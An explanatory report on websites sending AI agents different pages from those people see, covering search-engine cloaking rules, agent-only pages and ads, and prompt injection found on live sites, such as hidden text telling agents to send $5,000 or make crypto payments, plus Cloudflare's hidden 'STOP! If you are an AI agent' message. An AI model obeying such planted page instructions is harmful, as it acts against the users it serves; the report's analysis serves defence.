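SPLX, Zychlinski, Search Engine World and Saxton all built the pages they tested, so their results show what an attacker could do but aren't evidence of real attacks. Chen and colleagues mention a defamatory biography among "reports from 2026" of content served only to AI fetchers, but it appears to be the biography of Zerphina Quortane, a fictional person.

Malicious instructions for AI systems appear on live sites. Unit 42 found pages with text instructing AI tools to praise a spa, rate a job applicant highly, buy running shoes or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. One scam advertisement contained 24 attempts to get past an AI ad checker, though Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working against a checker in actual use. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found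 sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Unit 42's examples involve text placed in the page itself, often invisibly, rather than a server that changes the page when an agent visits.

Live sites also send some content only to agents, but the known examples are milder. Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, found that the magazine sent AI crawlers a plain copy with advertisements that no human visitor would see. Chen and colleagues found four sites, apparently including TIME, that sent AI systems, but not browsers, text written for AI systems. Apart from the advertising, this text was documentation or an introduction to it. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a live site sending false facts or malicious instructions only to agents. However, an attacker could send the altered page only to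 agents whose network address proves who they are, and Chen and colleagues could check for that with only one company's fetcher.

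## Search engines' rules against cloaking and their enforcement

Websites were sending altered pages to search engines long before AI agents existed. *Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) traces the term "cloaking" to at least 1999, when it spread through the new business of search engine optimisation (SEO), which tries to move a client's pages up the search results. The journalist Danny Sullivan wrote in 2000 that every major performance-based SEO firm he knew of used cloaking. The page that ranked best was often very different from the page the client wanted people to see, so firms sent the first to the crawler and the second to visitors. Search engines responded with rules and penalties, which are the closest precedent for dealing with a site like the Miramar's.

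### Google's definition

Google defines cloaking as showing different content to users and search engines with the intent "to manipulate search rankings ...". Besides the travel page that hides discount drugs, Google gives the example of a page that adds text or keywords only when a search engine requests it, so a change as small as the Miramar's single altered line would be enough.

But the rule covers differences between what people see and what search engines see. The Miramar sends Googlebot the same "no refunds" line that it sends Ana, and changes it only for AI agents, so this is not cloaking by Google's definition, although Ana has been misled. If the developer added Googlebot to the list of names that get the changed line, the hotel would risk a penalty from Google.

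In 2006, Google's guidelines told site owners not to deceive users "or present different content to search engines than you display to users", which, taken literally, banned any difference, whatever its purpose. The current definition requires intent, and the word "and" suggests that the site must intend both to manipulate rankings and to mislead people. Google probably doesn't read it so strictly, because it lists the page with the extra keywords as cloaking even though a visitor may find roughly what she searched for.

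Google makes an exception for paywalls. A newspaper may let Google's crawler read a whole article while most people see only the opening, as long as the crawler sees what a paying subscriber would see and the newspaper follows Google's guidance on free samples. Google also allows some separate versions made for technical reasons, such as a text copy of a site that its crawler could not otherwise read.

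### Bing's rule

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, has a similar rule. Its first official guidelines, published in 2012, listed cloaking among five practices site owners should avoid, according to Search Engine Watch's *Bing Launches Webmaster Guidelines, Offers SEO Webinars* (2012). Microsoft's *Report March 2026* (2026) still lists it as a spam tactic, for which Bing may demote a site or remove it from the index.

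Microsoft has been more open than Google about the difficult cases. In *Bing and cloaking detection* (2007), Microsoft's search team acknowledged that not all cloaking is spam and said it tried to take this into account, but advised against cloaking "in any situation". This gives honest site owners very little idea of what Microsoft would penalize.

### BMW and Ricoh

The best-known penalty for cloaking dates from February 2006, when the Google engineer Matt Cutts announced in *Ramping up on international webspam* that Google had removed bmw.de, BMW's German website, from its index. One of the site's pages about new cars was made for search engines, and when a person opened it, a script immediately sent their browser to a completely different page. According to DW's *Google Removes BMW's German Web Site From Search Index* (2006), Google said the site's code contained many references to popular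 search terms, such as "new cars" and "used cars", that users would not see.

BMW's server may well have sent the same code to everyone. The browser and the crawler ended up with different pages because the browser ran the script and the crawler apparently didn't. This made the trick easier to expose than the Miramar's, because anyone could load the page with scripts turned off. One reader of Cutts's blog did this on BMW's French site and reported finding another such page.

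BMW denied the accusation. "We are not misleading our users in terms of content," a spokesman said. The claim had some merit, since people looking for new cars did reach a company that sells them. But the 2006 guidelines prohibited showing search engines different content as well as deceiving users, so it wasn't a defence. BMW would have a better argument under today's wording, although it would still have to explain why it filled pages with search terms and hid them from people.

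Cutts expected BMW to ask for readmission, explain who had created the pages and give some assurance that the pages wouldn't return. BMW removed them, Google processed its request, and the site was back within days. In *Recent reinclusions*, Cutts announced the return of both BMW's site and Ricoh's German site. He had said that Google would remove ricoh.de "for similar reasons", and Ricoh had since deleted pages similar to BMW's.

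Many of Cutts's readers thought Google had been too lenient with BMW. They estimated that its site was missing for less than a week, and several said their own small sites had been missing for months without explanation. Google had given another carmaker a 30-day removal for hidden text on its European site, and ended that penalty only two days early. Cutts replied that not all penalties last 30 days, and described a trade-off between removing spam and removing sites that many users look for by name. Because people who search for "BMW" want BMW's website and a search engine that can't find it looks broken, removal, Google's strongest penalty, is hardest to sustain against the best-known companies.

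One reader disagreed that Google had favoured BMW, because Google had publicly called the company a spammer and the news was reported worldwide, whereas small sites are removed without publicity. BMW's removal was short, but the publicity probably did more to warn other large companies than another three weeks out of the index would have.

Questions about large sites came up again. Search Engine Roundtable's *Search Engine Cloaking / IP Delivery*, an archive of trade news, lists a June 2006 headline giving Sullivan's view that the *New York Times* was cloaking but not spamming. An August 2008 headline asked whether Apple was cloaking its iTunes content and Google was ignoring it, and one from November 2012 accused the video site Dailymotion of cloaking adult videos. These are weaker evidence of favouritism than the BMW case, because an accusation in a headline doesn't establish what Google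 knew or did. However, O'Reilly's *Content Delivery and Search Spider Control*, a chapter for SEO practitioners, also says that many sites, "large and small", appear to serve crawlers different content without a penalty.

### Penalties and appeals

Google can penalise a site through its automated systems or through a manual action, taken after a person reviews the site. In either case, the site may rank lower or disappear from the results.

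The difference matters most to an owner who wants a site back in Google's search results. After a manual action, Google notifies the owner through Search Console, its service for website owners. The owner can then fix the problem or dispute the finding in a reconsideration request. Google describes this procedure in its rule on site reputation. BMW went through a similar process in 2006, when the term was "reinclusion request".

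An automated demotion involves no such exchange. Google uses an AI-based system called SpamBrain to find spam. Google tells site owners whose rankings fall after an update to check its policies. If they make changes, the site may recover once the automated systems learn "over a period of months" that it has improved. A business demoted by mistake could lose money during those months. Bing also lets the owner of a removed site appeal after fixing it, according to Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* (2025).

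### How well enforcement worked

To measure the results of enforcement from outside the search companies, Wang and colleagues collected more than 47 million search results from Google, Yahoo and Bing from March to August 2011. They visited the linked pages posing both as a person arriving from a search and as Googlebot. They searched for trending topics every four hours and for pharmaceutical terms every day, and checked the top 100 results each time.

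| | Google | Yahoo | Bing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trending searches: share of results cloaked, to early May | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.25% |
| Pharmaceutical searches: share of results cloaked | 9.4% | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| Trending: cloaked results gone from the top 100 within two days | 45% | 25% | not reported |
| Pharmaceutical: cloaked results gone from the top 100 within two days | 30% | 10% | not reported |

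Wang and colleagues chose searches that scammers were likely to target, so these percentages don't describe the web as a whole. Rates varied widely even among drug searches. For "viagra 50mg canada", 61% of Google's results were cloaked, compared with 7% for the median pharmaceutical term.

Trending topics change too quickly for a cloaker to build up a page's ranking. In searches for these topics, cloaked pages were 4.7 times as likely to be in positions 91 to 100 on Google as in the top ten. Drug names stay the same for years, which gives cloakers time to raise their pages' rankings, and cloaked results for drugs were as common in the top ten as anywhere else in the top 100.

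Bing's low figures could mean that it was better at catching cloakers or that cloakers targeted it less. Wang and colleagues think cloakers targeted it less, because the large networks of linked pages that they used to raise rankings appeared in Google's and Yahoo's results but not in Bing's. However, Bing could also have filtered those networks out, so this evidence doesn't rule out better detection.

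Cloaked results disappeared faster than ordinary ones. For trending searches on Google, nearly 40% of cloaked results had left the top 100 within a day and about 65% within a week, compared with about 35% of all results within a week. Perhaps 30 percentage points of the loss were therefore related to cloaking. Enforcement may not explain all of that difference, because the tricks used to raise a page's ranking can stop working on their own.

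Search engines removed individual cloaked results fairly quickly, but often not quickly enough to make cloaking unprofitable. Most cloaked results kept their high positions for at least 12 hours, and Wang and colleagues thought 12 hours of traffic from a popular search would likely cover the cost of reaching those positions. Over 80% of the pages were still cloaked a week later.

The study can't show how many cloaked pages the search engines kept out of the top 100, or how many businesses avoided cloaking for fear of a penalty. Search engines and cloakers have also changed their methods since it was published in 2011. But it helps explain why removal worked quickly on BMW and poorly on drug sellers. BMW had one German website and a brand to protect, while many of the drug sellers used other people's sites. More than a quarter of Google's cloaked pharmaceutical results were on .edu and .org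 addresses, whose good reputation raised their rankings. When Google removes a hacked university page, the university loses its place in the results and the drug seller moves to another page. The university may not know why its page was removed, because someone who visits it directly sees the usual content.

Like BMW, the Miramar can't easily abandon its own website, so a credible threat of removal would probably deter it from lying about its terms there. But an attacker who wants to steal an access key can put the page on any site.

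### The May 2026 change

Until 2026, Google described spam as content designed to deceive users or to manipulate its systems "in order to rank highly". On 15 May 2026, it widened the description to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to Google's *Latest documentation updates*, the change was meant to clarify that the policies apply to all of Search. This includes AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the results, and AI Mode, a more extensive version of AI search.

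The change matters because these features draw on pages in Google's index. Suppose the Miramar told Googlebot that it offered free cancellation, hoping an AI Overview would repeat the claim. Under the old description, it could have argued that it wasn't trying to rank higher in the list of links, but it can no longer use that defense. Google's definition of cloaking still refers only to search engines and rankings, but this hardly matters here because Google says it may act against any kind of spam it detects.

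The update's new wording covers AI responses in Google Search, but it doesn't mention pages that a site sends to ChatGPT-User or Claude-User, or to Google's own Google-Agent when it opens a page to carry out a user's task. PPC Land (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that the update makes explicit that the cloaking rule applies to "AI crawlers". If the Miramar alters its page only for these agents, Googlebot receives the unaltered version and Google has no false page in its index to penalise.

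Enforcement may also lag behind the new description. PPC Land notes that Google introduced its rule on site reputation in March 2024, began enforcing it manually that May, and was still developing automated detection in 2025.

### Rules for pages that agents fetch

Microsoft comes closest to having an equivalent rule. In February 2026 it rewrote Bing's guidelines to cover its AI assistant Copilot and Bing's grounding results, the pages supplied to a language model as the basis for an answer. A site that breaks the guidelines may become less eligible for grounding or disappear from Bing's index, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026). A cloaked page could therefore lose its influence on Copilot's answers as well as its search ranking.

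Bing also has a specific rule against hidden instructions. Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* reports that an earlier version of the guidelines prohibited content that attempts prompt injection on "language models used by Bing", with demotion or delisting as the penalty. The 2026 rewrite expanded this into a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation, according to Search Engine Journal. The guidelines cover content that Bing finds, indexes and supplies to its AI products, so they don't clearly apply to a page that an agent opens live for a user and that Bing never sees in the same form.

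OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* explains to website owners how to let the company's search crawler in, how to keep a page out of search or training, and how to label buttons and forms so that ChatGPT's agent can use them. It contains no rule against sending ChatGPT a different page from the one people see, and no penalty for doing so.

OpenAI does have a rule of this kind for advertisers. Its *Ad policies* require an advertisement to match the page it links to, and prohibit misleading claims about prices. A program called OAI-AdsBot may visit that page to check that it complies, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OAI-AdsBot*. If the Miramar advertised free cancellation in ChatGPT and linked to a page that read "no refunds", OpenAI could reject the advertisement. The advertising rules don't apply when ChatGPT makes the same false offer in an ordinary answer after reading it on the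 hotel's altered page. OAI-AdsBot also identifies itself in its User-Agent string, so a dishonest advertiser could send it a special page too.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic or Perplexity has a rule about altered pages. Any of these companies could filter out deceptive sites without announcing it. In a February 2026 post quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, Google search analyst John Mueller wrote that AI services would have to filter out sites that are "purposely abusive". An unpublished filter might protect users, but it can't deter site owners who don't know about it.

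### What gave search engines leverage

Google could punish BMW because it could remove BMW's site from its index, and BMW wanted the visitors that the index sent. OpenAI also has a search index and could drop a site from ChatGPT's search answers. It could also refuse to open the site's pages when users ask for them, which requires only a list of blocked addresses. How much a hotel would fear either penalty depends on how many guests it gets through ChatGPT. OpenAI tags the links in its answers so that site owners can count the visitors who come from them.

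A search engine also needs evidence before it can penalize a site, so it has to see the page that human visitors see. This is difficult if the site checks visitors' network addresses. In a sample of 20,000 cloaked results, Wang and colleagues found that more than half came from sites that checked whether a supposed Googlebot really came from Google. They concluded that the only clear way for a search engine to get around such checks automatically was to use addresses that the cloakers didn't yet know.

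In 2007, Microsoft tried visiting sites while posing as a searcher, and many site owners were furious. The visits distorted their traffic statistics, triggered their advertisements, and filled their logs with search terms that were unrelated to their sites and sometimes indecent. Microsoft fixed some of these problems and asked owners to contact it before blocking it. One replied that he was already blocking its addresses and that it was no loss because so few people used the search engine. Bing says it still compares the pages that bots and people see. Its product manager Fabrice Canel told owners who were considering separate pages for bots, "We'll crawl anyway to check similarity," according to Practical Ecommerce.

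An AI company could make the same check, but it would have to send visitors that don't identify themselves. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots for allegedly doing this to get around blocks. The AI company's purpose would be different, but a site owner couldn't tell that from the logs. Companies whose agents also run in users' own browsers already have access to the versions of many pages that users see, but using them for the check would mean collecting what individual users view, including pages from their logged-in accounts.

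Search engines could also make a penalty visible. BMW learned from Google, and then from the newspapers, what it had done wrong and what it had to remove. Today, a site owner who receives a manual action gets a notice and a way to respond. If an assistant stopped recommending the Miramar without telling the hotel, the hotel might not notice for months, and might then think its prices were the reason for the lost business.

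Google gets some of its evidence of cloaking from the public, through a spam report form. A similar form would help an AI company less, because its users rarely have both the agent's and the human visitor's version of a page to compare.

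## When a separate version for agents is legitimate

An honest hotel may also want to send Ana's assistant a different page from the one she would see, because the ordinary page can be hard for software to read or take a lot of computation to process.

Many sites send browsers a nearly empty page with scripts that fetch the prices and descriptions and fill them in. A visitor that doesn't run scripts gets only the nearly empty page. *Your Website Now Has Two Audiences* (Butcher, 2026) reports that this happens to GPTBot, ClaudeBot and most similar crawlers, and that AI assistants may then skip the site or get its details elsewhere. Butcher works for Akamai, which sells a remedy. Google's John Mueller, who has no such interest and sees little need for special AI pages, also said that scripts still seem hard for many AI systems, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Mueller Questions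 Need For LLM-Only Markdown Pages*.

The other reason is cost. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and AI companies charge developers by the token. HTML, the code behind web pages, contains a lot of text that no reader needs. Markdown needs much less text for formatting, marking a heading with a # and a list item with a dash. Cloudflare measured one of its own blog posts at 16,180 tokens in HTML and 3,150 in Markdown, about 80% fewer, according to Markdown Everywhere's *Cloudflare Just Made Markdown the Language of the Web*. That is probably near the top of the range, since Jesus and Morrison, in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, describe Cloudflare's savings as "up to 80%" in some cases. A shorter page is also less likely to exceed an agent's limit and lose its last paragraphs, which may well include important details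 such as a hotel's cancellation terms.

There is less evidence that agents give better answers from such pages. Jesus and Morrison had an agent answer technical questions from Cloudflare's documentation and from other companies'. With Cloudflare's, it used 31% fewer tokens and reached the correct answer 66% faster than the average for the others. But the sites also differed in content and organisation, so the format may explain only part of the difference.

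### Dynamic rendering

Search crawlers had trouble with scripts long before AI agents did, and in 2018 Google suggested dynamic rendering as a workaround. The site's server checks whether each request comes from a crawler that can't run the page's scripts, for example by reading the User-Agent string. If it does, the server passes the request to a second server, which loads the page, runs the scripts and sends the crawler the result. Other visitors get the ordinary page, and their browsers run the scripts.

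Dynamic rendering serves different versions of a page depending on who is asking, but Google's *Dynamic rendering as a workaround* says that Google generally doesn't regard it as cloaking if the versions have "similar content". A site that shows people a page about cats and crawlers a page about dogs is cloaking. That example doesn't help with harder cases like the Miramar's, where the two pages are similar but the one line that differs misleads Ana.

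Google's original documentation recommended dynamic rendering as a stopgap until crawlers improved, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Finally Releases Dynamic Rendering Documentation* (2018). In August 2022, Search Engine Roundtable also reported, Google changed the documentation to call it "not a long-term solution". Google now prefers methods that send every visitor a finished page, which scripts can then make interactive, because it says dynamic rendering adds complexity and takes more resources. Its own crawler had also become much better at running scripts, so Google no longer needed the workaround, though many AI fetchers still do.

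### Content negotiation

With content negotiation, the visitor asks for the format it wants. On 12 February 2026, Cloudflare launched a feature called Markdown for Agents, which works as follows, according to Cloudflare's *Markdown for Agents*:

1. The agent requests the page at its usual address and adds the header "Accept: text/markdown".
2. Cloudflare fetches the HTML page from the site's own server.
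3. It removes menus, page headers, footers, scripts and styling, and converts the rest to Markdown.
4. It sends the result with one header that labels it as Markdown and another that reads "Vary: Accept".

The last header is for caches, which store copies of pages to avoid fetching them again. It indicates that the address has more than one version, depending on the format requested. Without it, a cache could give the agent's copy to the next human visitor, who would see what SSW calls "a wall of plain text". Anyone who inspects the response can also see from the header that another version exists.

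The site's owner only has to switch on Cloudflare's Markdown conversion. Cloudflare makes the copy from the same HTML that browsers receive, so the owner has no separate version to edit. But the conversion apparently doesn't run scripts, so a page whose HTML is empty until scripts run would become an empty Markdown file. Cloudflare has a separate tool that opens the page in a real browser first. Unless the site has set its own policy, Cloudflare also adds a header to the Markdown copy that permits AI training.

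Few agents requested Markdown when the feature was launched. Jesus and Morrison report that in February 2026 only three of seven agents did so by default, and all three (Claude Code, OpenCode and Cursor) are coding tools. Only 3.9% of the popular sites they scanned would have responded with Markdown. *Markdown, llms.txt and AI crawlers* (dri.es), written by the owner of a site that offered Markdown, reports that none of ten AI bots used content negotiation there in a month. ChatGPT-User made 13,864 requests, and just 8 were for the separate Markdown addresses the site also provided. Some agents do request Markdown, though. In *Cloudflare Markdown for Agents. I Tracked Every AI Request for 44 Days*, Mohanadasan reports 1,421 such requests on another site.

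Every HTML page of Cloudflare's documentation contains a hidden message that begins "STOP! If you are an AI agent or LLM" and tells the agent to request the Markdown version instead. This is an indirect prompt injection with an honest purpose, but an agent that has learned to distrust hidden instructions would probably ignore it.

### Agent pages

Scrunch and Adobe sell products that send a special version of a page to agents that haven't asked for one. Scrunch's *How AXP Serves Content to AI Agents* describes a rule that the customer installs at its CDN to check each visitor's User-Agent string against a list of names, including ChatGPT-User and PerplexityBot. If one matches, the CDN gets the page from a Scrunch server instead of the customer's own. The agent receives a page that works without scripts and may contain new summaries, "clarified" claims and other changes approved in advance.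 The address stays the same, so a person who clicks on the agent's citation gets the ordinary page.

Adobe's LLM Optimizer works much the same way. According to Adobe's *Optimize at Edge*, the product starts with a snapshot of the page after the scripts have run, which is essentially dynamic rendering for AI agents. The customer can then add AI-generated summaries and lists of questions and answers, or simplify complicated passages. Adobe shows the customer both versions side by side before publication and can restore the original within minutes.

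Knowing that a site uses LLM Optimizer is not enough to tell whether its agent pages are faithful to what people see. Customers who use only the snapshot give agents the same text, while those who use all its features give them a partly rewritten page.

### The dispute over cloaking

Scrunch argues that its agent pages aren't cloaking because they don't go to Googlebot or Bingbot and aren't meant to deceive. Scrunch is probably right that Google's definition doesn't cover them. But that definition doesn't cover the Miramar's altered page either, so withholding agent pages from Googlebot is no evidence that users get accurate information. Scrunch's standard list of targets includes OpenAI's search crawler, although Scrunch says its product affects only live retrieval and not search indexing.

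Robert MacCloy of Scrunch makes a bolder argument in *What actually works for AI search optimization* (2026). He writes that no "AI-native" platform has a policy against cloaking, because the idea makes no sense in AI search. In his view, nobody is deceived because the model answers from the exact text it received, and people rarely click on the citations anyway. But Ana was misled because her assistant passed on what it received, and such a deception is harder to discover when people rarely click.

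Adobe has a better defence because it is about the content. It says the snapshot only restores text that people and search engines already see, and that the summaries contain nothing a person couldn't find on the live page. A page that met this standard would not have misled Ana about the refund. But Adobe lets customers "refine or rewrite altogether" the suggested text before agents receive it, so whether a page meets the standard depends on the customer.

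One critic, Conductor, sells competing tools for visibility in AI search. Its article *What Is AEO Cloaking?* names both products and calls sending bots a different HTML structure or format "ultimately just cloaking." That goes too far, because Google accepts dynamic rendering, which does the same thing. Conductor has a stronger point when it asks what happens if a site mistakes Google's crawler for an AI bot, because the site would then risk a search penalty.

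Staff at Google and Microsoft objected to separate pages in February 2026, mostly on practical grounds. On Reddit, Mueller asked whether AI bots would treat Markdown as anything more than a text file, whether they could follow its links, and what would happen to the site's navigation. On Bluesky he called converting pages to Markdown "such a stupid idea", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On Serving Markdown Pages To LLM Crawlers* (2026). When the search consultant Lily Ray asked him about pages made only for language models, he replied, "Why would they want to see a page that no user sees?" PPC Land (2026) dates the exchange to 5 February. In the same exchange, Bing's Fabrice Canel warned that such pages double the crawling and are "often neglected, broken". On 14 February he asked Ray how anyone would notice a half-broken Markdown page and who would fix it, according to Search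 Engine Roundtable.

In these replies, both men argued that separate pages are unnecessary and likely to break, which can be true even of an honest page. PPC Land took the replies as a warning that the practice may violate the rules against cloaking, but neither man said so in the words it quotes.

Their argument is also stronger against Markdown than against snapshots. Mueller pointed out that language models have always learned from ordinary HTML, but this doesn't help a fetcher that receives an empty document. Google publishes Markdown versions of its own developer documentation. According to Search Engine Journal's *Mueller Explains Why Google Uses Markdown On Dev Docs*, Mueller defended them as a "temporary crutch" that may save coding tools some tokens, but said a Markdown copy of a shoe's specifications wouldn't sell more shoes.

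The best alternative to separate pages is to build the finished page on the server and send it to everybody. Agents can then read it without running scripts, and the site doesn't need to recognise them. MacCloy agrees that this would work, but says he has given similar advice to hundreds of people and most couldn't follow it because rebuilding a complicated website is so hard. Although he sells separate pages, the difficulty is real, and it gives an honest company a reason to use a snapshot in the meantime, but not to add claims to it.

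### A test of equivalence

The arguments on both sides suggest four questions to ask about a page made for agents:

- Does it have the same facts, prices and conditions as the human page, and does it leave out anything that would matter to the user?
- Can a person open it?
- Did the agent ask for this version, or did the site choose it?
- Does the site disclose that the versions differ?

Suppose a shop sells a kettle for €45 with a two-year guarantee. Its page has 200 customer reviews, and a third of them complain that the lid leaks. The shop could send agents any of these versions:

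| Version | Same content? | Can a person open it? | Who chose it? | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown copy of the whole page | Yes | Yes, by requesting Markdown | The agent | Yes, in the headers |
| Copy without the reviews | No, the complaints are missing | Only by posing as an agent | The shop | No |
| Copy with added product claims | No, people never see the claims | Only by posing as an agent | The shop | No |

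The Markdown copy passes. It may still be a poor choice for an agent trying to buy the kettle, because text-only copies remove the actions that agents need, as Manic (2026) argues in *The Text-Only Version Of Your Website Strips Out The Wrong Layer*. But an agent that chose Markdown can still request the page with the buttons.

The copy without reviews is harder to judge, because every sentence in it is true and also appears on the public page. The shop may have dropped the reviews to save tokens. But if Ana asks whether the kettle has any known faults, her assistant will find none, and she may buy a kettle she would have rejected after a minute on the public page. The shop could largely fix this by stating in one line that it left out 200 reviews and where to find them. The assistant could then fetch them, or at least tell Ana they exist.

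Disclosure helps much less when the agents' copy adds claims. Suppose it calls the kettle "the safest choice for families with small children", and the public page doesn't. Even with a notice that the shop wrote this page for agents, Ana's assistant wouldn't know which sentences are missing from the public page. Even if the claim is true, customers and competitors can't challenge it when they never see it, and a shop that could support it would have good reason to show it to parents too. Searchable's *We Built a Dual-Served Content System for AI Crawlers* describes a real system in which each important page has a separately written file for machines, with calls to action and "trust signals". Such a file passes the content question only if the human page makes the same claims.

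The content question matters most, because a difference in content is what misleads the user. The other three questions affect whether anyone can discover such a difference. A shop that identifies agents by name and sends them a faithful copy without telling anyone harms no one, but from outside it looks the same as a shop that is hiding a difference. Scrunch acknowledges that a person can open its version of a page only by imitating one of the targeted agents, which few customers would know how to do.

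An agent that requests Markdown may still receive false content. Cloudflare's automatic conversion makes it difficult to add a false line, but a site that handles these requests on its own server can put anything in the Markdown version.

### Why "the same content" is hard to define

Even an automatic conversion can change the information a reader gets from a page. Cloudflare's conversion removes footers, so if a hotel mentions its city tax only in the footer, the agent sees the room price but not the tax. It also keeps a block of structured data that describes the page for software and that browsers don't display. If the hotel has updated the visible price but not the one in that block, the agent receives both the old and new prices.

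Sometimes the same page is less informative to a machine than to a person. Jesus and Morrison give the example of Cloudflare's documentation for an obsolete tool. A person sees from a large banner that the tool is out of date, but a crawler may collect the instructions without the banner, and a model trained on them may later recommend the tool. Cloudflare therefore redirects training crawlers from such pages to current ones, which probably improves the models' advice.

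Summaries are a bigger problem because they have to leave things out. Suppose a hotel offers "free cancellation up to 48 hours before arrival, except during trade fairs", and a tool that simplifies text for agents drops the exception. The shortened text uses only the hotel's own words and is still accurate for most guests, but it is false for anyone staying during a trade fair. Adobe adds its summaries to the page and keeps the full text, so a model that reads it can still find the exception. Adobe's simplification feature is riskier because it rewrites the original passage.

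It can also be unclear which version of the human page to compare with the agent's. MacCloy points out that large sites run so many tests and personalisation tools that almost nobody there can say which version of a page is authoritative. This makes small differences hard to measure, but it doesn't excuse showing agents a claim that appears in none of the versions people see.

Finally, two versions that start out the same can unintentionally become different, which Conductor calls accidental cloaking. Suppose a hotel offers free cancellation on both its pages, then changes its terms to "no refunds" on 1 June but doesn't update the agents' copy until 8 June. For that week, Ana's assistant still reads that cancellation is free, as it would have on the Miramar's page, although nobody at this hotel meant to deceive her.

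Such mistakes can last a long time because the people who would normally notice them never see the agents' copy. In a June 2026 episode of Google's podcast *Search Off the Record*, Mueller said that users complain when their own page fails to load, but if the version for language models breaks, "no user is going to tell you". According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Cautions Against Markdown Versions Of Websites For AI SEO*, his colleague Martin Splitt added that Google had learned this from dynamic rendering, which was hard to debug and often caused more problems than it solved.

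A site can reduce drift by producing both versions from the same data. Butcher proposes keeping prices and stock levels in a shared store and reading them for each request, because a cached copy may give an assistant last week's price. Adobe refreshes its snapshots within minutes of a change to the original. It can't safely do this with summaries, which the change may have made untrue, so it withdraws the altered version until a person has checked it.

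## Advertisements, decoys and shortened text for agents

Some sites deliberately give agents altered pages for reasons other than stealing passwords or lying about prices. *Time* magazine sells advertising space in the agents' version of its pages. Other sites try to waste scrapers' time or keep their most valuable text away from AI companies. Any of these practices can affect someone like Ana, who only wants her assistant to read a page for her.

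### Advertisements in Time

Time began making Markdown copies of its web pages in June 2026 and started putting advertisements in them on 28 July. Mobian, a New York advertising technology company, produces both the copies and the advertisements. The first advertisers were Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional association.

According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, Mobian writes questions and answers from the advertiser's brief, and the advertiser approves them as a PDF. Time puts one advertisement on a page. Advertisers can choose a subject, a range of dates or one of Time's lists, such as the Time100. These lists attract many bots when they come out. Time charges a premium but won't disclose the price.

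Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, told Digiday that bots outnumber people on the site most days. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* reports that Time has blocked AI bots by default since May. Time lets in about 70 agents and shows the rest a paywall, according to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026).

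The first news reports didn't explain how the advertisements reach an agent. Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, worked it out by requesting pages under the names of different browsers and bots. He got 264 KB of HTML when he identified himself as Chrome, but a short Markdown document from the same address when he used the name of an OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity bot, although he hadn't asked for Markdown. When he used the names Googlebot and Bingbot, he got the human page, presumably because of the search engines' rules against cloaking.

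About a quarter of the Markdown pages he fetched had an advertisement between the headline and the article. The advertisement for Ally, a bank, starts with a "sponsored content" label and a description of the company. Two tables of facts follow, with a column for sources, then a list of claims and seven questions with answers. One question is "What online banks have no ATM fees?", which people are more likely to ask a chatbot than a news magazine. The advertisement ends with a block of structured data for software and the legal disclaimers.

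Each time an agent fetches the page, the advertisement gets a new random ID. The advertisement's links pass this ID to Ally's website, so Time can connect a click with a particular fetch. Schmalbach found another ID in the headers, along with an instruction that stops caches from storing the page, and concluded that Time logs every visit as an advertising impression. But the headers he published appear to come from an article without an advertisement, so Time probably uses that ID to count page visits.

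Neither ID shows that a model used the advertisement or that a person heard about Ally. Mobian therefore asks AI search engines the advertisement's questions and scores how often, how favourably and how accurately they describe the brand. Digiday's *Ads for AI agents have a measurement problem* argues that this doesn't track whether real users get the advertiser's message.

### Why two tests disagreed

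Lane's first results were wrong. He had used curl, a common download tool, and the server refused his requests when he identified himself as GPTBot, ChatGPT-User or Claude-User. He concluded that Time blocked training crawlers and live fetchers and made money only from search crawlers. But when he sent the same names from a Python program, all three received the Markdown and the advertisements. Changing the headers made no difference, so the remaining explanation was the TLS fingerprint. Time's CDN, Fastly, scores that fingerprint and apparently flagged curl's as an impostor's.

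Two days later, Schmalbach reported that Time refused GPTBot and ChatGPT-User but accepted OpenAI's search crawler. He doesn't name his software, but his results match Lane's first ones so closely that he probably made the same mistake. MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier* says The Register replicated his findings with tools that simulate crawlers. This is good evidence that Time sends AI bots a different page, but these tools can have the same fingerprint problem.

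Lane's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Curl has the same fingerprint whichever name it uses, and the server accepted it under the name of OpenAI's search crawler, so Time or Fastly must check some names more strictly than others. Neither man could send requests from OpenAI's network addresses. The real ChatGPT-User probably gets the advertisements, but only Time's or OpenAI's logs could confirm this.

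The two also disagree about where the advertisements appear. Schmalbach found none in a health article and wrote that they were on list and section pages, such as Time's best inventions of 2025. Lane found them in ordinary articles too. Lane's account is more likely to be right, because a single article without an advertisement isn't surprising if only a quarter of pages have one, and Time also lets advertisers choose subjects and dates.

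Lane also compared the server's behaviour with Time's llms.txt, a file in which a site gives information to AI systems. The file allows OpenAI, Perplexity and two other companies and disallows everyone else. Anthropic isn't one of the four, but its bots still get the Markdown and the advertisements.

### How the label gets lost

Lane found that advertisements made up 41% to 70% of the bytes on pages that had one. PMI's advertisement was 20 KB on pages of about 30 KB. The share is high partly because Markdown makes the article small. Schmalbach's health article took up 303 KB in HTML and 13 KB in Markdown, so a 20 KB advertisement added to it would make up about 6% of the HTML page but 60% of the Markdown one. Bytes are also a crude measure of influence, since some of them are tracking links and structured data.

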